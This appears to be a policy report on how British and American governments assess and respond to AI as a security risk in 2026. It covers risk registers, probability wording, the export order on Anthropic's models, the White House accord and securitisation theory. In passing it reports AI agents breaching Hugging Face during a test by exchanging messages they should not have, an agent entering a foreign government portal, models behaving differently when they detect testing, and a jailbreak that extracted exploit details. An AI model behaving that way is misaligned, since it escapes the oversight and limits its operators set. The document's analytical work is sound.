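The case for including slow problems is that they can make emergencies worse. British officials designed the *Chronic Risks Analysis* so that planners could consider several risks together. Officials in an employment department may not ask whether people who have lost their jobs would follow evacuation advice, and an emergency planner may not know where jobs are disappearing.

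The case against treating economic disruption as a security problem is that economic departments have most of the remedies, such as training, benefits and taxes. Security officials could also wrongly blame AI for the disruption. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* reports Lambert and Schindler's findings and presents the decline as a problem that employers can address by reorganising training and mentoring.

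A security warning might also increase the mistrust it describes. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* cautions that a public debate focused on job losses can have unintended effects on democracy. Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's effects. But a government that said nothing would also risk losing the trust of people who later lost their jobs.

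Treating mistrust as a security problem is also dangerous because citizens often have good reasons to distrust their government. Chen Yixin's account of political security in China leaves little room for such reasons, since it counts a loss of faith in the system as a harm to the state. The British approach is safer because it treats mistrust as a long-term pressure without calling distrustful people a threat. An emergency planner who expects some residents to ignore an official video can arrange for wardens to knock on doors, without needing to know why those residents distrust it.

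## How reliable are official estimates of these risks?

Emergency planners have limited budgets, so they need to know how likely each emergency is. Governments have careful methods for estimating this, which work reasonably well for familiar dangers such as floods but less well for AI, because the technology changes quickly, developers hold much of the evidence and there are few serious incidents to count. The British forecasts from 2023 and early 2024 that can be checked have mostly held up, but officials worded some of the most important ones in ways that make them impossible to test.

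### How British officials score an emergency

For each danger in the National Risk Register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They do this for every risk so that they don't compare a mild flood with a terrible pandemic, according to Cabinet Office guidance later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The scenario is not a forecast of the most likely outcome, as the UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) states explicitly.

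Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period, and how much harm it would do. They consider seven kinds of harm, including damage to human welfare, essential services and the economy.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |

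A future pandemic scores four for likelihood and five for impact. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts, because hostile threats change faster. Two risks with the same likelihood score can therefore have different chances of happening over the same period. A cyberattack with a 5% chance of happening in two years has about a 12% chance of happening in five, if the danger stays constant.

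The department responsible for a risk estimates its likelihood and impact, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition. Panels of outside experts now review the results. The department usually knows the subject best, but it may also have a policy to defend. Until July 2026, for example, one British department both promoted AI and kept the government's register of AI risks.

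### Why AI has no score of its own

Officials leave chronic risks unscored partly because these risks develop slowly and have no clear date. Scoring them could also count the same harm twice. For example, a gradual loss of trust in photographs could have its own score and also raise the score for election interference.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* still classes AI as a chronic risk, but departments must now show how chronic risks affect the emergencies they score. If AI makes it easier to attack a water company, the likelihood score for that attack can rise even though the entry is about water.

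Asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios for losing control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that AI is classed as a chronic risk and pointed to the separate AI risk register, according to Parallel Parliament. This only partly answers the question, because an agent that shut down a hospital's records would cause an acute emergency. The government published the 2026 register on 14 July, the day after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face and two days before the company disclosed it.

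Officials score the risk of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, but they have several past pandemics to count and no comparable history of AI emergencies. They could still describe an AI emergency without scoring it, as Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* says they have done for a military attack on Britain. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach, building its scenarios around six critical uncertainties. A minister can use these scenarios to check whether a plan would work in several futures without knowing which is most likely.

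### What "likely" means

The UK Government included the full British scale of probability words in its 2023 assessment of generative AI. American intelligence analysts use a similar scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis.

| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
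| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Neither scale includes "could" or "may." American analysts state their confidence separately, to show how good the evidence is. They can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment if the little evidence available suggests it will happen.

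Even careful wording can mislead when a warning involves several steps. Suppose British analysts judge it likely that criminals will obtain an AI tool capable of breaking into hospital networks. If they do, it is likely that they will shut down a large hospital, and if that happens, it is likely that other hospitals will be unable to take its patients. The probability of all three is:

- at the low end, 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 17%
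- at the high end, 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42%.

A reader who sees three steps each described as "likely" may conclude that patients will probably have nowhere to go. On the British scale, that outcome is somewhere between "highly unlikely" and "a realistic possibility". Each step would need a probability of about 82% for the whole sequence to reach 55%.

The same calculation can also understate a danger, because other sequences of events may lead to the same harm. If three independent sequences could each leave patients without care, and each had a 17% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 43%.

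### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The American formula can express risk as a sum of money. If a hospital has a 10% chance of being a gang's target in a given year, an attack has a 30% chance of success, and a successful attack costs £50 million, the expected loss is £1.5 million a year. A backup system that halved the chance of success would save £750,000 a year on average, so it would be worth buying for £500,000.

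The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2008 critique by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who showed that the formula fails when its parts are related. Suppose five of ten hospitals have no weaknesses and an attack on any of the other five has a 60% chance of success. The average success rate is then 30%. If the average chance of being attacked is 10%, the formula gives a 3% chance of a successful attack per hospital. But if attackers choose only the weak hospitals, the true average is 6%. AI may make this error larger by helping attackers identify weak hospitals.

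An average also does not distinguish a bearable loss from a ruinous one. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing £15 billion has an expected cost of £1.5 million, the same as the hospital attack. A government has good reason to care more about the larger loss, but the formula gives both risks the same priority.

### Forecasts whose date has passed

The UK Government's assessment of generative AI, published in October 2023, made predictions "to 2025", though in places it used an 18-month period, which ended in April 2025. The NCSC's first AI assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, was published in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. In the table below, predictions from both are judged against events up to the end of 2025.

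The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make deceptive messages more effective. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Of those who received a personalised message written entirely by AI, 54% clicked on the link. The same share clicked on links in messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary mass email.

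| Judgement | Probability given | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK Government, October 2023** | | | |
| AI will amplify existing risks more than create new ones | No range | Borne out | Most documented cases were fraud, extortion and spying |
| AI will fully automate hacking | 25–35% | Borne out as unlikely | People still intervened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 |
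| Less skilled attackers will carry out attacks that were beyond them | 95% or more | Borne out | Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a ransomware seller seemed unable to build the product without AI |
| Open models will overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Borne out as unlikely | The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close in January 2025 but did not take the lead |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | No range | Not borne out | Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence of AI in cyberattacks, but manipulation was not yet widespread |
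| Criminals are "less likely" to create novel malware | No range | Untestable | AI-generated ransomware went on sale, but officials did not define "novel" |
| Synthetic media "could" be a large proportion of online content by 2026 | No range | Untestable | "Could" is compatible with any result |
| **NCSC, January 2024** | | | |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | 95% or more | Untestable | Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI |
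| AI will improve deceptive messages | 95% or more | Borne out | Heiding and colleagues' experiment |
| Criminals will be able to buy AI hacking tools | 95% or more | Borne out | Bengio and colleagues found underground markets |
| The most advanced uses will appear before 2025 | 25–35% | Borne out as unlikely | The first detailed public case dates from 2025 |

Seven of the 11 judgements were borne out, one was not and three cannot be tested. That is a respectable record, but several of the successful forecasts were easy to make. For example, criminals were already selling hacking tools to one another, so it was easy to predict that they would add AI. The three untestable judgements include the one that matters most to the public, that attacks would become more numerous and damaging.

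A single result is also weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Analysts who call an event unlikely should expect it to happen about three times in ten, so a fully AI-automated attack in 2025 would not have meant they were less competent. The government would have to grade dozens of forecasts that used the same term to learn whether the analysts' percentages are accurate. It could make grading easier by stating in advance what would count as success, such as a number of attacks in which investigators found AI-written code.

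### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Twelve days later, the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gave a second account from an unnamed American official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

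The official's account supports part of Warner's claim, but finding a vulnerability is easier than breaking into a system. The unnamed official may also have relied on the same information as Rudd, in which case the two accounts are not independent.

After The Economist printed the quotation, some social media users wrote that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Warner was describing an internal test, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat.

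More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives raised a different doubt in a letter asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They did not deny that the test took place, but if they were right, the result may owe as much to weak government systems as to the model's abilities. It would also be more worrying in one respect, because attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Some signatories worked for companies that use such models, so they had an interest in keeping access.

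An outsider would need to know how many systems the NSA tested, what access the model had at the start, whether defenders were trying to stop it and whether older tools would have worked too. The agency has good reason to keep much of this secret, since the details could help a real attacker. But without naming any systems, it could confirm roughly what share of them the model entered.

Warner receives secret briefings and may have repeated Rudd's words accurately. He was also arguing for compulsory tests of AI models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case. The public evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the test found serious weaknesses, but it gives no independent support for "almost all".

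### Developers' evidence and tests that become too easy

Governments also depend on evidence from AI developers, who have a commercial interest in how their models appear. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to have enough expertise and access to check developers' claims.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to treat a source that may be unreliable. If officials consider a company's account 80% reliable and the company states that its model is safe, they have 80% support for believing it. The other 20% is ignorance, not evidence that the model is dangerous. To reduce that ignorance, officials need evidence from someone else, and a second agency that repeats the company's figures does not provide it.

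Independent tests have limits too. Once a model passes a test on every attempt, the test can no longer show whether the next model is better. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a less reliable guide to what they will do in ordinary use.

Estimates of trends based on tests can also change quickly. When the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to five, the growth implied over two years rose from eightfold to 28-fold. A planner who used the first figure in a two-year forecast would have prepared for a much weaker attacker than the second figure implies.

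### Few incidents to count

No AI-caused disaster has disrupted a whole country since governments began issuing these warnings in 2023, but that is only slightly reassuring. If the chance of such a disaster were 20% a year, there would still be a 51% chance of three years without one. Earlier models were also weaker, so we can infer little from their record about the danger from stronger ones.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the problem is worse for human extinction. They say extinction is too unlike past events for anyone to infer its probability from them, so the estimates lack the justification that policy needs. Estimates also vary widely. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at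 25%.

Lohn uses a die to explain the difficulty. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, and one has a star and two are blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the three sides you haven't seen could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. The single estimate of one in three doesn't show that uncertainty.

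He recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for a danger and, separately, how strong it is against. Their answers may reveal a disagreement between two experts who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. One may have good evidence that a catastrophe is improbable, while the other has almost no evidence either way. A minister might respond to the second expert by funding research.

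Nobody can list all the ways frontier AI might cause harm, so *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that analysts describe hypothetical disasters in detail, estimate the probability and losses of each, and then repeat the process. This could reveal dangers that officials had overlooked, but a vivid story can make an improbable event seem likely. The risk of cyberattacks is easier to estimate because they happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics.

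### What 111 security practitioners expect

Governments often ask experts when data are scarce. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

Their main worry was hostile actors misusing AI, which 72% ranked among the top three threats to American national security. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%, or from "highly unlikely" to "likely" on the British scale. One in four put the probability of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more.

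These figures describe what a particular group believes. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already considered AI an important issue. A larger sample does not correct for biased recruitment, though in a foreword two supporters of the project describe the sample size as a protection against bias. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

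Of the 350 people invited to take the survey, more than two-thirds did not complete it. Among those who answered, 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more. That is about 97 people if everyone who completed the survey answered that question. The share among all 350 could be anywhere from 28% to 96%, depending on what the rest thought.

The survey is more useful as evidence of how little officials agree. People with similar jobs and access to similar information gave very different probabilities, so the answer a minister got would depend heavily on which one they consulted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting responses on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the practitioners made their estimates before that example of the danger was public.

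## What do governments do once they call AI a security risk?

In 2026, officials still disagreed about how likely most of these dangers were, but governments acted anyway. The US government used export controls, which let it stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad, and put the intelligence director in charge of AI policy. The British government expanded testing and cyber defence and began considering new legal duties. Many of these measures are voluntary or unfinished. The main exception was a US order in June 2026 that took two AI models offline worldwide.

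### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let federal officials examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation was voluntary. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

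Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer networks. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

Early reports differed about who had sent it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* attributed it to the White House, but a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses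 to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited two powers:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under the export regulations, it can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

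Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished.

Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, lost access, as did its developers in Canada. TechSpot reported that the company said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. On 23 June it asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

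### Was the order justified?

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which was based on a copy of the letter. He needed to make this finding to use the regulation, but he gave no facts to support it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

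The technique came from researchers at Amazon, who had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, cutting off Fable 5 did very little to keep these capabilities from foreign spies. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, though outside security experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

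Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order in Congress. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not describe that evaluation in detail. A cautious official could still have had reason to act quickly, because Fable 5 relied on its safeguards to block the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way round all of them.

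The legal basis was weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's code or the numerical settings that make it work. According to Mayer Brown, the department had said for years that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access.

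The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model millions of questions and use the answers to train a copy. The danger is real, but the regulations already exempt the machine-readable version of a program in a similar case, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A power concerned with Chinese or Russian military intelligence also seems hard to apply to a Canadian who writes software for lawyers.

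Two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter asking for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### How the order ended

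In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He withdrew all the controls in a second letter on 30 June, writing that "a license is no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. S&P Global described the restriction as only partly reversed, which was true only of the first letter.

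Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no right of appeal.

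The order was meant to prevent misuse by foreign intelligence agencies. It would have done little to stop the agents that breached Hugging Face a month later, because they were running inside a developer's own test. The order also made the danger of dependence more visible, since customers around the world lost a service over a dispute between one government and one supplier.

Officials had already stopped one release, so other developers could see what might happen if they refused to cooperate. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

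The rules of that process were still secret in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Officials have good reason to hide test questions that would help a hacker, but they could publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can challenge the result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

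1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also tries to ensure that they do not break into other systems unintentionally.
2. A team inside the company checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

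The first layer covers both misuse and AI systems acting beyond their instructions. The third layer could be valuable because developers now do much of their own testing. An auditor who had examined OpenAI's test environment before July might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages.

However, the accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and sets no common test, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could therefore hire an auditor who examines only the finished model, not how the company runs experiments. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

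### New task forces and a small testing centre

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force is meant to coordinate federal AI work and keep the United States in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the appointment gives an intelligence chief a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy.

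The White House released few details about the Force, so most of what is known comes from press reports of its charter. The Hindustan Times reports that the Force will study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water supplies, as well as biological threats. It has 120 days to send Trump a report, which should arrive in early 2027. The report is also supposed to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

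The Force will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards to the government. It can recommend this requirement, but Congress would probably have to create it. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. It deals with foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters who compromise or manipulate American AI technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors need someone to charge, so the task force addresses misuse and would have little to do if an AI agent caused damage that nobody intended.

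These bodies need reliable evidence about what models can do. In the hearing on the Anthropic order, Kessler said this work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times as much. The comparison understates the American effort, because the National Security Agency also tests models and does not publish what it spends. Kessler's bureau, meanwhile, wanted to increase its budget for enforcing all export controls from $122 million to $301 million, although enforcement does not help officials identify which models are dangerous.

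### Security replaces safety in Britain

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, and it continued to study the loss of human control over AI.

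The change left other regulators to handle questions such as whether a recruitment program treats women unfairly. It also let the institute's small staff of specialists concentrate on dangers that few other bodies could test for. But the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published five months later, warned that biased data could deepen inequality, so officials still considered bias a national risk after removing it from the institute's work.

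The UK government announced further measures on 12 October 2026, after the summer's agent incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and that ministers would extend the work. This helps protect against both hackers and agents that overstep, because both can get in through the same flaws. The figure would be more informative if the government had also said how serious the flaws were and how many remained.

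Much of the rest committed officials only to considering further measures. They would "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI systems that evade human oversight, look at how companies could report near misses, and study how to respond to incidents involving agents. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) draws a comparison with Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The comparison supports funding technical staff. It also supports giving them legal powers, because the inspectors could enter a factory without the owner's permission, while the AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation.

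Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, long before they proposed adding AI to it. The bill would cover data centres and IT firms, and would let regulators impose duties on suppliers that essential services cannot easily replace. This makes it one of the few measures that deal with dependence. Ministers could also order organisations covered by the bill to act against a threat to national security.

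The bill is separate from the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, which provided £210 million to improve the defences of public bodies. Ministers have also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the wider economy.

### How compulsory incident reporting would work

Governments learned about several of the 2026 incidents because companies chose to disclose them. A compulsory system would have to settle several things in order:

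1. **What counts.** The law has to define an incident, and perhaps a near miss, such as an agent that finds a hospital password but does not use it.
2. **When the clock starts.** Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, organisations would send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours.
3. **Who receives the report.** That body needs people who can understand it at night and at weekends.
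4. **Who else needs a warning.** Other organisations may be using the same model, or may have the same weakness.
5. **What investigators publish.** Developers can learn from one another's mistakes only if they hear about them.

Whether a reporting law works can depend on how it defines an incident. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But it counts a loss of control as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control.

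A short reporting deadline also helps only after someone has noticed the problem. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, so a 24-hour rule would not have required a first notice until the tenth day. A legal duty to keep detailed records and check them would have shortened the delay more than a tighter deadline.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters. If there were 100 near misses for every serious incident, a country with two serious incidents could learn from about 200 near misses. Pilots in the United States have reported their mistakes to a confidential system since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional ones. AI companies may hide near misses if each report could lead to a lawsuit, so governments may have to offer some protection for honest reports while still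 holding companies responsible for actual damage.

### Preparing for an emergency

The British government warned in October that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies the government is designed to handle. It has not published a plan for responding to such an incident, but the main tasks in a response are fairly clear.

If an AI agent begins changing records at a hospital, staff first have to realise that an agent is responsible and find out who runs it. They then disconnect the affected computers and cancel any passwords the agent has used, while someone asks its developer or owner to stop it. Doctors need paper records or a clean backup to keep treating patients. Staff have to check what the agent changed before they reconnect anything, and officials have to warn other hospitals.

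Anthropic switched off two models for everyone soon after receiving the order by letter, which is some evidence that a developer can act quickly on a request if a government has enough power over it. Britain has much less power over an American company. The bill would let ministers give orders to a British data centre, but many frontier models run abroad. An agent could also be running on a freely downloadable model, which no developer can switch off. British officials therefore need agreements with foreign governments and companies before an emergency, and the telephone numbers of people who can stop a model at any hour.

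### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact might provide such agreements. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Narayan said in October that AI would be a central focus. Seven weeks later Burnham proposed that the G20 adopt his four guardrails on human intervention, openness, independent checks and public confidence.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so an incident-reporting system shared by its members would cover most leading developers. It would have been useful in June, when an American company's AI agent got into an Australian government portal. Parts of the proposal resemble measures governments already accept. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, and Chinese guidance calls for a person to approve an agent's high-risk actions.

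G20 leaders work by consensus and cannot force a member to keep its promises. Trump rejects further guardrails, and Beijing distrusts American calls for caution. The easiest agreement to reach would be a general statement like the Bletchley Declaration. A narrower deal, such as a promise to warn another country within a day of discovering that an AI agent has entered that country's networks, would be more useful and easier to check.

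### Which dangers get the most attention?

The table shows which of the four mechanisms each measure addresses. "Main" means officials designed the measure largely for that danger, and "partly" means it would help somewhat.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Misuse | AI acting beyond instructions | Dependence | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Anthropic's models | Withdrawn | Main | No | No | No |
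| US review of models before release | Voluntary | Main | Partly | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Main | Main | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Report due in early 2027 | Main | Partly | Partly | No |
| Justice Department task force | Operating | Main | No | No | No |
| AI Security Institute's tests | Operating | Main | Main | No | No |
| British use of AI in cyber defence | Expanding | Main | Partly | No | No |
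| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed law | Main | Partly | Main | No |
| British work on agent incidents and near misses | In preparation | Partly | Main | Partly | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Partly | Main | No | No |

Eight of the ten measures in the table have misuse as a main target, and four have AI acting beyond its instructions as one. Only one is largely about dependence, and none is designed to deal with lost jobs or mistrust. These counts support the view that governments' security measures concentrate on misuse, though they do not reflect the money or staff behind each measure.

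Governments do have other policies for the neglected dangers. In Britain, financial regulators oversee large cloud companies, and the government has training schemes for people whose jobs may change. But the gap in policy on dependence on AI suppliers is still hard to defend. A hospital that loses its AI supplier needs a backup whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty AI agent or a letter from the US Commerce Department, and few of these measures would provide one.

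## Is it wise to treat AI as a security problem?

National security powers let Howard Lutnick restrict Anthropic's models with a single letter in June 2026. Supporters of treating AI as a security problem think acting this quickly could save lives in an emergency. Critics fear that officials will misuse these powers or neglect harms that don't look like emergencies.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

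Researchers call this process securitisation. In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) described security as a particular type of politics that can cover the economy, society and the environment as well as war. Ministers deal with most public issues through ordinary politics, by debating them, passing laws and setting budgets. An issue becomes securitised when someone persuades others that it threatens survival and that the usual rules should be set aside.

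Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the main parts of the theory:

- The securitising actor declares the threat, and is usually someone with authority, such as a minister.
- The "referent object" is whatever the actor claims must survive, often the state but sometimes an industry, a nation's identity or the climate.
- The audience, which may be the public or other politicians, has to accept the claim.
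- Emergency measures go beyond the normal rules, for example through secrecy, special powers or force.

An actor who calls something a security threat has made only a "securitising move" until the audience accepts the claim. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have used terrorism, not road deaths, to justify mass surveillance and war.

The theory doesn't settle whether a danger is real, since an audience can accept a false alarm or reject a true one. Three years before the book, Wæver had warned in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that a state claims a special right to act when it calls something a security problem, and that its leaders can easily use this right for their own purposes. He and his colleagues were therefore wary of treating more issues as security problems. Other scholars reply that some dangers, such as climate change,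 are so serious that governments should treat them as emergencies. People who disagree about AI policy often have this same argument.

### Andy Burnham's warning, step by step

The theory fits the first part of what Andy Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November 2026. The actor was a prime minister, who could expect people to listen. He said AI systems might soon build their successors and escape human control, so the thing to protect was people's ability to govern the technology, and with it their safety. His immediate audience was the committee of MPs, but he also needed to convince the other G20 leaders, because most frontier developers are outside Britain.

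Burnham's approach stops fitting the security model when it comes to emergency measures. He proposed an international agreement, set up a Cabinet committee and promoted a bill that was already before Parliament, but he did not claim a power to stop a company from training a model. British officials had also followed a grave warning with a modest response in 2023. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, they wrote that people's ability to develop powerful AI was outpacing their ability to make it safe, and that the first step was to understand the systems better.

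Burnham may have thought the danger less immediate than his words implied, or he may have had no useful power over American companies. He may also have been preparing the public for stronger measures later. His words alone don't show which explanation is right.

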